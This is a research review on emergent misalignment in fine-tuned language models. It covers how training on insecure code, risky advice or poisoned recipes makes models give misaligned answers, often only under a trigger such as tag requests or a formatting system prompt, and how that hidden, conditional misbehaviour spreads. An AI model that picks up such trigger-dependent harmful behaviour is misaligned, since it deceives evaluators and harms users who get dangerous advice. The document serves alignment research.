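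The models nevertheless gave misaligned answers mostly when a question asked for tags. The rate was 12.2–22.8% on general questions with that request and 0.0–1.0% on the same questions without it. Ordinary training without tags had produced rates of 9.5–23.5%. Rewording the request roughly halved one model's rate but left it above 10%, so that model was responding to more than the exact words.

The separation was weaker for other subjects. After training on risky financial advice, the models gave misaligned answers to 6.25–16.25% of questions without tags and 21.25–40% with them. Saxena suggests that financial ideas such as risk and return are harder to separate from general knowledge. Each rate in the medical experiment comes from only eight questions, answered 50 times each, but the gap there is far too large to be sampling noise.

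This is evidence against a strong preference for short descriptions or few circuits, because "misbehave" is simpler than "misbehave when asked for tags". It is weaker evidence against a preference for small parameter norm. In the earlier models, a small L2 norm spread a response over every cue that was always present, so each cue produced only part of it. Suppose a harmless answer normally leads by 8 points, and the full harmful response adds 10 to the harmful answer's score. The model then misbehaves 88% of the time, but if removing the tags halves the response, it misbehaves only 5% of the time. A small-norm solution could therefore appear to misbehave only when asked for tags, even though removing them only weakens the response. Saxena did not test this.

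Mixing good examples into harmful training data can also teach a model to misbehave only under certain conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. With a system prompt requiring answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 25%. With the same prompt but only 20% insecure code, it was 22.3%.

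In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. These results fit the prediction that a few honest answers about other subjects can outweigh the bits saved by dropping a condition. The tendency still spread beyond recipes, but mainly to situations that resembled the harmful examples.

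Dubiński and colleagues also found that training GPT-4.1 on the educational version of the insecure code, which seemed harmless in the original study, makes it misaligned when test prompts mention an educational purpose. A rate of 0% on general questions is therefore weak evidence that a tendency has stayed narrow. This also applies to the narrow medical models, although scaling up their add-ons was a useful separate check.

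### Spread follows similarity

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts where misalignment will spread. They averaged that activity over the fine-tuning prompts, then measured how far the activity on each of 822 other prompts was from this average, using one minus the cosine of the angle between them. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

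The figure overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. For the three advice datasets, more open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, which could explain part of the effect. They found no such pattern for insecure code. Distance also did not predict how answers changed when they reworded a prompt or added random words to it.

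Similarity can explain why a narrow solution needs a larger norm. Let x and x′ be vectors of length 1 that represent a training question and a new question, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. In a linear model, the smallest change to the weights that produces a response of 1 on x is x itself. Its response on x′ is c, so the tendency spreads in proportion to similarity. The smallest change that produces 1 on x and 0 on x′ is

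(x − c · x′) / (1 − c²)

and its squared norm is 1/(1 − c²). If c is 0.8, the narrow change has 2.8 times the squared norm of the general one. If c is 0.3, it has only 1.1 times. Confining a tendency is expensive when the new questions resemble the training questions, and nearly free when they don't.

This calculation reproduces the larger norm of the narrow medical models, which helps explain why they were more sensitive to noise. It requires only that the model represents medical and general questions similarly, not that it has a general concept of evil. But the calculation doesn't explain the difference in loss, because both changes fit the training question perfectly.

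The same mechanism should also spread harmless lessons. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on well-behaved examples can cause misbehaviour in a different context when the original model represents the two contexts very similarly. The model may then carry over an answer that is right in the first context but harmful in the second.

### One misalignment mechanism or several

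Evidence from bad advice supports the simplest account of emergent misalignment, but evidence from insecure code does not. On that account, models have a single direction in their internal activity for misbehaving, and any harmful dataset pushes them along it. Earlier work extracted nearly the same direction from models trained on different kinds of bad advice. Li and colleagues confirmed that match but did not find one between advice and insecure code. In the model Olmo, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

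Removing the wrong direction could increase misalignment. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction cut this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. The format of the data seems to matter as much as its content. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment rates by 52.5% on average.

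The fine-tuned models also behaved differently from models told to act evil. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 across four models trained on insecure code. It averaged −0.08 when the original models were instructed to be evil, with large differences between models. So "the model has become evil" is a poor description of the effect of training on insecure code.

The effects of different datasets may still depend on some of the same weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used one harmful dataset to identify a small set of weights, then deleted them before fine-tuning on another. This often reduced emergent misalignment, while deleting random weights did not.

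The two findings are compatible, because training on different datasets can use the same weights without pushing the model's activity in the same direction. A preference for few circuits would favour reusing those weights, but gradient descent without that preference would also favour reusing them if they already strongly affect harmful answers.

### Looking for a better-aligned solution with the same loss

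If training favours simpler solutions among those that fit equally well, it should be possible to find a narrower one with the same training loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for one by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several step-size schedules, including some in which the step size repeatedly rose and fell. They compared the runs to find pairs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

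The differences were small, at most about 2 points out of 100 on a set of 320 questions and about 4 points on a set of 200. The largest gap reached 16 or 17 points with only 24 questions, but it shrank steadily as the number of questions grew, which suggests it was mostly noise. In most of the other runs, too, a lower training loss went with more misalignment.

This fits the finding that the general medical solution had the lower loss. If every solution that training can easily reach becomes more general as it fits better, simplicity may rarely decide between solutions that fit equally well. But the search covered one model and one dataset, and different schedules may all lead to the same region of weights. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure sharpness, so they can't say whether the solutions differed in flatness.

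How early the misalignment spreads depends on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved models at regular intervals while training them on insecure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment was detectable. With bad medical advice, misalignment appeared once the models had learned about 39% of the task, and stopping early enough to avoid it always meant leaving more than a tenth of the task unlearned.

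The late spread after training on code resembles grokking, in which a network learns a narrow rule and then simplifies it. Weight decay can't be the cause, because over the run's roughly 40 steps it would shrink a weight by only 0.4%, even with a step size of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1. Part of the delay may be an illusion. A general tendency could grow steadily from the start and become visible only when it is strong enough to change answers, as in the medical models whose hidden misalignment appeared after scaling.

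Medical advice is also more like the test questions, many of which concern harm to people. So the difference between the two datasets fits the similarity account, and the medical comparison may make other tendencies seem harder to keep narrow than they are.

### How reliable the measurements are

Emergent misalignment is less universal than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models trained on insecure code, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that Betley and colleagues had picked their eight main questions after seeing interesting answers. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

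Even the length of the training answers can change a study's conclusion. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and later risky training barely affected the model. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, risky training could make the model misaligned again. They also failed to reproduce an abrupt internal change that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment.

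Models with the same misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Many pairs of fine-tuned models had identical misalignment rates on the usual eight questions. In the typical such pair, at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by 0.28 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase, while repeated measurements of the same model differed by only 0.07. Averaged over the models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on the usual questions but a clear increase in discrimination.

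Susceptibility also varied between models, from an average increase of 0.565 in one to 0.001 in another. Domingues and colleagues suspect that the second figure is so low because the model has an unusual architecture, and LoRA left many of its components unchanged. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, they found no clear relationship between susceptibility and model size. They trained each combination only once, so some of the variation could be due to chance.

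These problems make it risky to treat the 40% and 0% rates as precise measures of how far a tendency has spread. They don't invalidate the comparison between narrow and general medical models, because it used the same training examples for both and measured loss directly.

### Simple relative to what the model already has

The general medical solution changes the weights less than the narrow solution does, but it changes behaviour more. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that its predictions differed from the original model's about twice as much as the narrow solution's did, on both medical and general questions. A small change can have such a large effect only if the rest of the network amplifies it, so the network must already have had a representation that connects many kinds of bad behaviour.

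"Simple" here must therefore mean simple relative to the pretrained model, as in the definition of description length that lets a program refer to existing knowledge. A randomly initialized network has no concept of misbehaviour to refer to, so there would be no reason for training on the same medical data to make it output opinions about world domination.

Reinforcement learning can amplify such a head start. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a model that chooses among several fixed policies, or ways of behaving. It follows policy i with probability wᵢ, and training adjusts these probabilities to increase the average reward R̄. If policies 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward r*, their ratio changes according to

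d/dt ln(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂)(r* − R̄)

The right-hand side is positive whenever policy 1 starts out more likely, so policy 1's lead grows even though both policies earn the same reward.

Suppose a broad harmful policy starts with a probability of 2%, a narrow one starts with 1%, and unrewarded behaviour has the other 97%. When training has reduced the unrewarded behaviour to 50%, the broad policy is 6 times as likely as the narrow one. When the unrewarded behaviour is down to 1%, the broad policy is about 50 times as likely. The initial two-to-one preference grows this much without any penalty on complexity.

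Barzdukas and colleagues assume that training changes only which policy the model follows, but real training also changes the policies themselves. Their experiments used models they had built to contain separate policies. Still, the calculation shows why a model's starting point could matter more than how long a rule looks to a person. Pretraining text may favour the broad policy because people and characters who knowingly give harmful advice tend to be harmful in other ways too. Turner, Soligo and colleagues leave open the question of why pretraining produces such a broad and efficient representation of misalignment.
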